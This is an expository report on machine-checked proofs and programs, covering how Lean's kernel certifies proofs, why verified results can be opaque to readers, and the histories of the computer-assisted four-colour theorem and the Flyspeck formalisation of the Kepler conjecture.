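# Verified proofs and programs that no human understands

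## What a proof checker certifies and what a reader understands

Formal verification means stating a mathematical claim or a software requirement in an exact formal language and having a computer program check a proof of it step by step. For most of the field's history, people understood the proofs they supplied, and the machine checked them more strictly than a human referee usually would. AI systems now write proofs and programs too, and these can pass the check even if no person can follow them. Mathematicians faced an early version of this problem in 1976, when a computer worked through the cases of the four-colour theorem. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and gave the full result in machine-checkable form.

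Users of a proof assistant write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks every inference. The earliest proof assistant was Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in the second half of the 1960s. Dechesne and Nederpelt's *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath* describes his aim as a fully formal version of ordinary mathematical language. Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Coq (now Rocq) came later. Most of the recent cases use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Fortnow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich set up a nonprofit in 2023 to maintain Lean.

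Almost everyone who proves a theorem in Lean starts from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers write and other people review. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the library had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions (many of them generated automatically), with 770 contributors and 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. Its source passed 2 million lines on 28 October 2025 (van Doorn, 2025, *2 million*).

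Until recently, writing Lean was slow work for specialists. In September 2026, Fortnow remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more because AI will generate it. He also said that researchers had begun to use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before anyone has written it up in a form that explains it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem with its proof. It states that any proposition is either true or false.

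```lean
theorem a_or_not_a (A : Prop) : A ∨ ¬A := by
  by_cases h : A
  · exact Or.inl h
  · exact Or.inr h
```

The word `theorem` introduces a theorem named `a_or_not_a`. A colon means "of type", so `(A : Prop)` lets `A` stand for any proposition. After the next colon comes the formal statement, `A ∨ ¬A`, in which `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". The proof follows `:=`, and `by` means that it consists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. The tactic `by_cases h : A` splits the proof into two cases, and `h` names an assumed proof of `A` in the first and of `¬A` in the second. Each dot opens one case, and `exact` supplies a finished proof for it. `Or.inl` turns a proof of the left half of an "or" into a proof of the whole, and `Or.inr` does the same with a proof of the right half.

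Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, a single long expression in a much smaller language, and passes only that term to the kernel, the part of Lean that certifies proofs. In this language a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking its type, much as a compiler checks that a function expecting a number will receive one.

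*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, describes how the kernel checks a theorem. The kernel first confirms that the theorem's name is new and that its statement is a well-formed type with no undefined variables. It then works out the type of the proof term, starting with the innermost parts. In the first case `h` has type `A`, which is what `Or.inl` requires, so `Or.inl h` has type `A ∨ ¬A`. In the second case `h` has type `¬A`, so `Or.inr h` also has type `A ∨ ¬A`. Since both cases have this type, the whole term does too. Finally, the kernel compares this type with the statement that the user declared. The two must match after the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out computations. Lean therefore accepts `1 + 1 = 2` with almost no proof, because both sides compute to the same number. If the author had typed `Or.inl h` in the second case, the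 types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the theorem.

That leaves the axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The course page *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) runs it on this proof and gets Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type known to have one. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes. An axiom outside this list calls for suspicion, because a single false axiom can make false statements provable. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* declares a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

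The choice axiom appears because of `by_cases`, although nothing in the four lines above involves choosing an element of anything. For an arbitrary proposition, the tactic relies on a fact in Lean's library, that every proposition is true or false, and the library derives that fact from the three axioms by a rather surprising argument. The theorem in effect restates what its own tactic assumes. A reader can follow every line without knowing where the result comes from.

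This division of labour is called the de Bruijn criterion. However complicated the search for a proof, a user needs to trust only the small kernel that checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that users therefore don't need to trust tactics. The same is true of a language model that writes tactics. A proof doesn't need an explanation to pass the kernel's check.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including false ones, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, was comparing about three dozen checkers. The official kernel rejected all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Some checkers add little protection.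 Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

### How Lean checks a program

Verifying a program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, also requires a specification, which is a formal description of what the program must do.

```lean
def ins (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => [a]
  | b :: l => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: l else b :: ins a l

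def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []     => []
  | a :: l => ins a (isort l)
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, `[]` is the empty list, and `b :: l` is a list with first item `b` and remainder `l`. Each line that starts with a bar covers one case. The function `ins` puts `a` into an ordered list just before the first item that is at least as large. The function `isort` sorts a list by sorting everything after the first item and then inserting that item in its place. The specification is a theorem about `isort`:

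```lean
theorem isort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (isort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (isort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half requires every item of the output to be at most as large as every later item, `∧` means "and", and `Perm` requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each item appearing the same number of times. Both halves are needed because a routine that always returns the empty list would satisfy the first, since an empty list is in order, and a routine that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

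The proof, omitted here, is by induction on the length of the list. It first establishes that `ins` keeps an ordered list ordered and adds `a` without losing any elements. The claim holds for the empty list, and if it holds for `l`, these two facts imply that it holds for `a :: l`. The kernel checks this proof exactly as before, because a statement about a program is just another theorem.

The theorem covers all lists, which no amount of testing could do. But it covers only the two properties in its statement. `isort` makes about 500 billion comparisons on a list of a million numbers in descending order, yet it meets the specification as fully as a fast routine would.

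Lean's kernel checks the program that appears in the theorem, but the program that runs is a compiled version of it. To believe that the executable behaves the same way, one must also trust Lean's compiler, which translates the code into C, and then the C compiler, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains. The *Zero-Axiom Policy* of L4YAML, a software project verified in Lean, claims guarantees "as strong as the Lean kernel itself". That is right for the theorems about L4YAML's code but somewhat too strong for the compiled binary.

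### Three questions, one of them mechanical

When someone announces a verified proof of a famous conjecture, readers can ask whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement is the conjecture people had in mind, and whether anyone knows why it is true.

Software can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether that statement means what was intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates these questions and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For that category, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The tool can't confirm that the person wrote the right statement, and the manual lists human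 error there among the remaining risks. A short statement may depend on hundreds of definitions, any of which may be slightly off (in Lean's whole numbers, for instance, 2 − 5 equals 0). Mathlib relies on expert review to address this. Rothgang points out that a referee who receives a certified proof would still have to review the definitions.

Even perfect answers to the other two questions don't settle whether anyone knows why a theorem is true. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A proof by induction confirms the formula: it holds for 1, and if it holds for *n*, adding *n* + 1 to both sides shows that it holds for the next number. A reader of this proof can be certain of the result and still wonder where the formula came from. A second proof writes the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards, and pairs the terms. Each of the *n* pairs adds up to *n*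 + 1, so the two sums total *n*(*n* + 1), and the original sum is half of that. A kernel would accept either proof, but it doesn't test whether a proof explains the result.

A theorem can pass a proof checker without being important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Calude and Staiger (2022) argue in *Long and short proofs* that a long proof does not guarantee that its theorem is important or even non-trivial.

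### What makes a verified result opaque

In this report, a proof or program is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for one person to confirm every step. It is legible if a competent person can follow, with reasonable effort, how it works and why. It is opaque if nobody can do so at present, even if someone may be able to later. A proof or program can have either of the first two properties without the other. A page of algebra may be easy to confirm but give no hint of why anyone would try it, and a computation over a million cases, too long for one person to check, may follow a plan that can be explained in a few sentences.

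Opacity has at least four sources, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest obstacle to understanding a verified proof is its length. When Lean exports all of Mathlib in the form that kernels read, the file is 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines long, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes of processor time. A person who read one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need more than fifteen years, even if every line were easy. People can instead read the far shorter source that Mathlib's contributors wrote, which has names and comments meant for human readers, but a machine-written proof may have no such source.

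A short proof can also be opaque if it lacks an explanation. Its steps can all be present and valid without showing which one contains the main idea, why the author introduced a particular quantity, or what would fail without some assumption. The induction above and the proof of `A ∨ ¬A` are both slightly opaque in this way.

Unfamiliar concepts are a separate obstacle to understanding. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* quotes a theorem from the Mizar library: "L is continuous implies L is compact locally-compact sober Baire". It is one line long and every word in it has an exact definition, but only readers who have studied continuous lattices can understand it. Others can learn the subject from people who know it. If a machine invents its own intermediate concepts, there may not yet be anyone who understands them and can teach them.

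Finally, the knowledge may exist but be divided among many people. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes papers with twenty authors in which "each author understands their bit" and nobody understands the whole. He thinks this is fine. Proof assistants make such a division easier, because a contributor can prove one lemma without knowing what it is for, and the others need not check it. Rothgang cites the project that formalised a generalisation of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series. Its 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or not specialists in analysis, wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean. They worked from a detailed prose proof that anyone could consult, so the result did not become opaque. Without such a prose proof, the same method could produce a theorem whose proof nobody could explain.

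### The de Bruijn factor

De Bruijn noticed that translating careful mathematical prose into Automath lengthened it by a roughly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20, which did not grow as the book being translated went on. Wiedijk named this ratio of formal length to prose length the de Bruijn factor.

Wiedijk's first example is Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, which L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated into Automath. The prose takes up 189 kilobytes and the formal text 736, so the factor is 736/189, or about 3.9. Details such as long variable names and blank space affect file size, so Wiedijk also compares the two files after compression. They are then 42 and 155 kilobytes, and the factor falls only slightly, to 3.7.

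The extra length comes from spelling out details that a mathematician supplies without noticing. For example, Landau justifies one step with only *y* + 1 > *y*. The Automath version cites one theorem for that inequality and another to conclude that *y* + 1 is not less than or equal to *y*, then takes three more steps to reach the contradiction that Landau leaves to the reader. This detail makes the argument easier to check but, if anything, harder to follow.

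Wiedijk's page *The "de Bruijn factor"* collects more measurements, from 0.44 for a page of number theory to 8.8 for a passage of topology, with most near four. He suspects that people's habit of picking texts that suit their system explains this clustering as much as the mathematics does. The factor may be far larger for other texts. Two commenters under Fortnow's post discuss such a case, though neither offers a careful measurement. One, who is anonymous, gives a figure of around 1,000 for three AI-assisted formalisations of results about Turing machines, which involve a lot of bookkeeping. The other thinks that heavy use of AI inflates such code more than the subject does.

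The factor also requires a prose proof. Wiedijk restricts it to formalisations that translate an existing text, which was a natural way to work at the time. If a machine writes a proof directly in Lean, the factor cannot be calculated until somebody writes a prose version, and they would have to understand the proof first.

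## The four-colour theorem and the dispute over proofs too long to survey

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different ones. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map, provided that each region is in one piece and that regions touching only at a corner don't count as neighbours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois gave the first correct proof in 1976, using a computer for a case analysis that nobody could have done by hand.

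Their proof keeps Kempe's plan. It replaces each region with a point, called a vertex, and joins two vertices by an edge if their regions share a border. This gives a planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn without edges crossing. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. If some planar graph needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest vertices, and four colours would suffice for every planar graph with fewer vertices than that one.

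To reach a contradiction, Appel and Haken drew up a finite list of small pieces of graph, called configurations. They showed that the list is unavoidable, meaning that a minimal counterexample must contain at least one configuration on it. They also showed that each configuration is reducible, which means that it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample, because a colouring of a smaller graph always leads to a colouring of the whole.

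### A vertex with four neighbours

The easiest nontrivial configuration is a single vertex *v* with exactly four neighbours. Removing *v* from the minimal counterexample leaves a smaller graph, which therefore has a four-colouring. If the four neighbours use at most three colours, *v* can take an unused one.

Suppose instead that the neighbours, in clockwise order, are *a* (red), *b* (blue), *c* (green) and *d* (yellow). Together, *a* and all the vertices that can be reached from it by a path of only red and green vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring. Adjacent vertices inside the chain still differ from each other, and any vertex outside the chain but adjacent to it is blue or yellow, since a red or green one would belong to the chain.

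If *c* is not in the chain, make the swap. Now *a* is green, *c* is still green, and *v* can be red.

If *c* is in the chain, the swap doesn't help, because *a* and *c* just trade colours. In that case, a path of red and green vertices runs from *a* to *c*, and together with *v* it forms a closed loop with *b* on one side and *d* on the other. A path of blue and yellow vertices from *b* to *d* would have to cross this loop, which is impossible because edges don't cross in a planar graph and every coloured vertex on the loop is red or green. So the blue–yellow chain that contains *b* does not reach *d*. Swapping blue and yellow in that chain turns *b* yellow and leaves *d* yellow, so *v* can be blue.

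Either way the whole graph has a four-colouring, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. This argument is Kempe's. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* to illustrate the reasoning that their computer repeats.

### What the computer repeated

Kempe thought he had only one case left. Adding edges makes colouring harder, so one may assume that every face of the graph is a triangle. Such a graph with *n* vertices has 3*n* − 6 edges. Each edge has two ends, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 6*n* − 12. The average is therefore below six, and some vertex has at most five neighbours. If it has three or fewer, a colour is always free, and the argument above handles four. For five, Kempe made two swaps, one after the other. Each is harmless alone, but the first can change the chain that the second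 depends on.

To repair the argument, mathematicians gave up on the single vertex with five neighbours and looked for larger configurations around it. George Birkhoff found the first in 1913, a group of four such vertices forming two adjacent triangles. Mathematicians show that a list of these configurations is unavoidable by a method called discharging. They give each vertex a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, which makes the total 12. They then move fractions of charge between nearby vertices according to fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so some vertex must still end up with a positive charge. They choose the rules so that the surroundings of any such vertex always contain a configuration from the list.

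The reducibility check generalises the argument about *v*. The vertices around a configuration form a ring, as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* did. A program lists every colouring of the ring and marks those that already extend inwards. It then goes through the remaining colourings in rounds, marking a colouring if, however the chains outside the ring connect, some swap turns it into one already marked. The only geometrical fact it uses is that a red–green chain and a blue–yellow chain cannot cross. If every colouring is eventually marked, the configuration is reducible. A vertex with four neighbours takes one round, and the configurations of Inoue and colleagues take at most 25. Appel and Haken also allowed a weaker test, which shrinks the configuration instead of deleting it and so has fewer ring colourings to check.

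None of these steps is difficult, but there are a great many. Georges Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, puts the number of cases for a ring of size 14 at about 20 million. The 1997 proof has 137 configurations with rings that large, so those alone produce more than two billion cases.

Appel and Haken reduced their list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Other counts exist, such as the 1,834 in Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026). Appel and Haken's proof used more than 300 discharging rules. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 rules.

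Readers in 1976 found Appel and Haken's proof hard to accept both because it used a computer and because it included a very long case analysis done by hand. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection that when Haken's son gave a talk on the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while those under forty couldn't believe one that took 700 pages of hand calculation. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked some of the details and found an error, which led to rumours that the proof had failed. Appel and Haken replied in 1986 that the error did not threaten the result, and they described a routine for correcting such mistakes.

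### What Gonthier's formal proof settled

Readers could check the written arguments in the 1976 and 1997 proofs, but not the programs that both proofs also relied on. Gonthier points out that rerunning a program is weak evidence, since the second run repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 he tried to prove part of the 1997 code correct in Coq. He succeeded, but his specification of the code could still have been wrong. He could settle that only by formalising the entire theorem, which he finished in 2005.

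For reducibility, Gonthier wrote a checking program inside Coq and proved a theorem that any configuration for which the program returns "true" is reducible. Each of the 633 configurations then needs only a two-line proof, which cites this theorem and tells Coq to run the program. Lean accepts 1 + 1 = 2 by the same mechanism. Coq does not record the computation in the proof term, so the 20 million cases behind one of these short proofs are not written down anywhere.

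The written argument took longer to formalise than the code. Reducibility took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took a few years. A program that searches for a configuration looks for its inner part. The 1997 proof relied on a "folklore" theorem to conclude that the whole configuration, including its ring, then fits properly into the graph. Gonthier proved a version of this step in full, which let his program make a simpler check than the one used in 1997. He also wrote his own proof scripts for the parts of the discharging argument that the 1997 programs had not covered.

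The theorem he had proved was about hypermaps, which encode a map as three permutations of a finite set, and a sceptic would have had to read some 5,000 lines of combinatorics to see that it was the four-colour theorem. So he proved a second version about regions of the ordinary plane. To check what that version states, a sceptic has to read only about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers.

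Earlier runs of the code were evidence only that particular programs had produced particular outputs. Gonthier's proof established that those outputs have the meaning that the written argument relies on, and that the argument has no gaps.

Gonthier also claims that formalisation forces people to understand why a proof works. He has some evidence, because the project produced what he believes is a new combinatorial definition of planarity. Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, also thought that preparing a proof for a computer often makes it clearer to people. But the project clarified the theory around the computation. The formal proof does not explain why a finite list of reducible configurations should cover every planar graph, beyond showing that the search for such a list succeeded. A year after publishing his own proof, Robin Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that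 the theorem was "not yet fully understood", and the Coq version did not change that.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts Appel and Haken's result has to change the concept of proof. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the reducibility calculations would take more than a lifetime. People believe those calculations because they trust a machine, and their grounds for trusting it are empirical, as they would be for a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem known a posteriori, that is, partly from experience. He inferred that mathematics has empirical content, uses experiments, and can no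 longer claim more certainty than natural science.

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "surveyable" loosely, sometimes to mean that a reader can take in the proof as a whole and sometimes to mean that a reader can confirm each step. The four-colour proof fails only the second test. Its plan is clear, and someone who has followed the case of four neighbours already knows the main idea of the reducibility half.

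Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a proof that no mathematician can follow differently. The possibility of errors is a reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but not to redefine the word "proof". Teller seems right about the concept of proof, but his analogy is less help with Tymoczko's other claim, which was about how people know the theorem. When Teller can't follow a colleague's proof, the colleague still can, and knows the theorem by reasoning, but no colleague can follow the reducibility calculations in this way.

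Edward Swart, also writing in 1980, classed the proof with other proofs by exhaustion, which reduce a theorem to finitely many cases and check each one. The form of argument is the same whether the cases can be checked in one's head or need a computer. But this doesn't show that people know the results in the same way, because they can check every case themselves only when the list is short enough. Swart also argued that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, then no proof by exhaustion does. That goes too far, because a proof by exhaustion can explain its result when one reason runs through all the cases. The argument about four neighbours, for example, is a proof by cases that explains why such a vertex is harmless: the two chains cannot cross. No comparable reason is known for why the four-colour proof's list is unavoidable.

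Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. A person who does a long calculation on paper also relies on having copied each figure correctly. Appel and Haken's hundreds of pages of hand work suggest that Detlefsen and Luker are right. If so, Tymoczko was wrong to call this theorem the first of its kind.

Tyler Burge, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), denied that relying on a computer makes knowledge empirical. In his view, people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have a particular reason for doubt. They do not first need empirical evidence about the source, so a mathematician can know a theorem a priori by relying on a colleague or a computer. But readers in 1976 did have a reason for doubt, because programmers often make mistakes. To remove that doubt,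 they needed empirical evidence about the program and the machine.

Dag Prawitz's position looks the most defensible. In 2008 he agreed with Tymoczko that people who rely on a large computation for a theorem know it only a posteriori. But he didn't think this makes the theorem less certain, since a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

Gonthier's formal proof supports this division. It can't refute Tymoczko's premise that the proof is unsurveyable, and Tymoczko had granted from the start that the proof was formalisable. But it changes what readers have to trust, from programs written for one theorem in 1976 to the Coq kernel, which also checks many unrelated proofs. Gonthier says that users establish the reliability of such a checker empirically, by running it on many inputs. This evidence can mislead them. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without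 Comprehension*, cite a bug in Coq's kernel in the early 2010s that briefly let false theorems through. So the theorem still rests partly on experience, but Tymoczko's claim that it is therefore less certain than other mathematics is much harder to defend now than it was in 1979. The formal proof also doesn't satisfy those who, like William Thurston, wanted proofs mainly for the understanding they bring.

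### Larger proofs, and still no conceptual one

The list of configurations has grown since 1997. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used 2,822 so that every one would pass the stricter reducibility test, without any shrinking. Inoue and colleagues posted a proof in March 2026 that uses 8,202 because it proves a stronger theorem. The older proofs guarantee one place where a program can simplify the graph, while the new one guarantees a number of separate places proportional to the size of the graph. A program can therefore simplify many places at once, which cuts the time needed to colour *n* vertices from roughly *n*² steps to *n* log *n*. A follow-up by the same group, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), reduces it to a multiple of *n*.

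Inoue and colleagues say that no human needs to look at their configurations, since only the programs read the file containing them. The programs also handle the discharging argument, which involves more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, by sorting the neighbourhoods into groups that can be treated together. A machine with 256 cores completes all the checks in a couple of hours. Inoue and colleagues ask readers to verify the algorithms as they would any other mathematics, compare the C++ code with the pseudocode, and then run the code. They also had Google's Gemini model check the work, but note that this guarantees nothing.

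No proof assistant has checked the new proof. Its authors argue that this would require an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, and that so large a computation needs a language as fast as C++. Gonthier did not need such an account because he wrote his checker inside Coq, but his computation was much smaller. For now, the new proof's conclusion depends on code that nobody has formally verified, which is the weakness Gonthier saw in the 1997 proof.

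As of October 2026 there was no accepted conceptual proof, one that would show why four colours are enough without a mass of cases. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) uses ideas from physics to show that configurations are reducible, but this would still leave the list of configurations. Ding (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem*, claims to avoid reducible configurations altogether. However, people have regularly proposed incorrect proofs for more than a century, and Inoue and colleagues still state, in a version of their paper dated 5 October 2026, that all correct proofs use computers. Nobody knows whether a short proof exists, but Carsten Thomassen, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine in September that he would like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

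## The Kepler conjecture, from uncertain referees to a machine-checked proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Like the four-colour proof, it combined a long written argument with computations that nobody could do by hand. This time the referees said they could not fully certify it, and Hales spent more than a decade on a version that a machine could check.

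### How the 1998 proof works

Density is a property of a whole infinite packing, so the proof first reduces the problem to one ball and its neighbours. To do this, Hales divided space into pieces that he called decomposition stars. A simpler division gives each ball a Voronoi cell, the region of points nearer to its centre than to any other centre. The conjecture would follow if no cell could be smaller than those in Kepler's packing. This method works for discs in the plane, but *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains that it fails in space because a ball can have a smaller cell, shaped like a regular dodecahedron.

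The version that he later formalised relies on a local claim about packings of balls of radius 1. Each ball whose centre lies within 2.52 of a fixed ball's centre gets a score. The score is 1 if the ball touches the fixed one, at distance 2, and falls linearly to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that these scores never add up to more than 12. In Kepler's packing each ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12.

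A cluster that scored more than 12 would be a counterexample. Its graph has a point for each neighbour and a line between two points if their balls are close together. This graph is planar, and Hales proved that it must also satisfy a long list of conditions. He called graphs that meet these conditions tame. One program lists every tame graph. Another shows, for each one, that no real balls could form that pattern, because their distances and angles would have to satisfy contradictory constraints. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities. The proof also needs about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, involving functions such as square roots and arctangents, which a third program checks.

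### What the referees could certify

Twelve referees set out to check the proof. They did much of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University, and the whole review lasted five years, according to *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016). Hales recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit.

The journal editors, quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), said that every specific assertion the reviewers tested was essentially correct. The reviewers were strongly convinced that the approach was sound and led to calculations of a manageable size. But they could not reliably check every step, partly because the proof contained so many inequalities "having little internal structure". According to Adams, they described themselves as "99% certain".

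Someone who understands one of Hales's inequalities learns little about whether the next is true, whereas the reducibility cases of the four-colour theorem share one argument.

The programs were even harder to referee. Hales's code ran to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines of C, much of it copied. The code changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places, and each change affected every later calculation. By 2009, readers who looked on the project's website could no longer find one of the calculations cited in the published proof. The referees only glanced at the program that listed the graphs.

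The *Annals of Mathematics* published a version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published it in full in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. It says referees may not check the computer part "line-by-line" but will examine how the authors guarded against error. The policy was a reasonable response to a proof that nobody could referee in the usual way, but it meant publication no longer implied that someone had checked every step.

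### Flyspeck, part by part

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He admits that he began it out of frustration, to bypass the referees. He predicted that it would take 20 person-years, and it did. Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014) announced its completion on 10 August 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives the official account, and *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the final version in 2017.

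The formal statement represents a packing by the set *V* of its centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. It says that for every such *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a ball of radius *r* around the origin contains at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

of the centres. The large ball has *r*³ times the volume of a unit ball, so dividing the number of centres by *r*³ gives the density, apart from effects at the boundary. Dividing the bound by *r*³ gives π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and the second term vanishes as *r* grows.

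| Part | Size | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | about 700 lemmas | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | 18,762 graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | more than 23,000, after subdivision | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Hales offered a cash bounty for each lemma in the written argument, and groups in Pittsburgh and Hanoi did much of the work. He reran every submission before adding it to the project. Contributors could use any method as long as they proved the agreed statement and added no axioms.

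The tame graphs were the first part of the proof to be verified. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program inside Isabelle and proved that its output includes every tame graph. Isabelle then ran the program, which in the final version goes through about two billion graphs, and confirmed that every graph in the output matches one on the list. The program sometimes produces graphs that are not tame, but a later step eliminates them. A missing graph would be a more serious error, because it could leave a counterexample undetected.

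Hales and colleagues explain the linear programs with a small example. Suppose a cluster required *x* + *x*² ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 2. Write *y* for *x*² and keep only the fact that *y* ≥ 4. The constraints *x* + *y* ≤ 3, *x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≥ 4 are all linear, and adding the last two gives *x* + *y* ≥ 6, which contradicts the first. In a larger system, one has to multiply the inequalities by suitable weights before adding them. An unverified program can search for the weights, because HOL Light only has to add the weighted inequalities and confirm the contradiction. For about half of the graphs, reducing the problem to linear constraints loses too much information, so the software splits it into cases.

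Checking the nonlinear inequalities took by far the most computing. The method, interval arithmetic, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, to show that *x* − arctan *x* is positive when *x* lies between 1 and 2, one can subtract the range of arctan *x* from the range of *x*. The result, −0.11 to 1.22, includes negative numbers because the calculation ignores that both terms contain the same *x*. An estimate that also uses the function's derivatives narrows the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves the inequality. The inequalities in the proof have up to six variables, and the software cuts their domains into smaller boxes until the estimates are good enough. The computation is slow because HOL Light proves the result of every arithmetic operation as a theorem instead of relying on the processor's arithmetic. A second run at Radboud University in October 2014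 gave identical results.

### The errors that formalisation found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the main estimate, the hardest part of the written argument. Hales had claimed he could assume that certain regions around a ball were simple polygons, because he could slide groups of neighbouring balls around until the regions had the right shape. He had overlooked the possibility of a moving ball hitting another one on the far side of an intervening region. The 2009 paper by Hales and colleagues gives a long new argument that this never happens, so the claim was true but its original proof was incomplete. They found the gap by carefully writing a more detailed text for formalisation, not through a proof assistant, and the formalisation of that text had barely begun.

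Formalisation also exposed a bug in the Java program, in a shortcut based on symmetry. The 1998 computation never ran the faulty lines, so its list of graphs was complete, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. The original list had 5,128 graphs, including duplicates and some that were not tame, when 2,771 would have been enough. The later figure is 18,762 because the definition of "tame" changed.

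The Flyspeck team formalised a different proof from the 1998 one, with a completely different collection of nonlinear inequalities, and they say that they cannot vouch for the original text or code. The formal proof gives readers much better grounds for believing the theorem, but it does not show whether the 1998 proof, which the referees had to judge, was correct.

### The blueprint

Hales preferred to overhaul his proof, whereas some people who formalise a proof try to copy it faithfully. Each week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalising what he had would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always decided that revising would.

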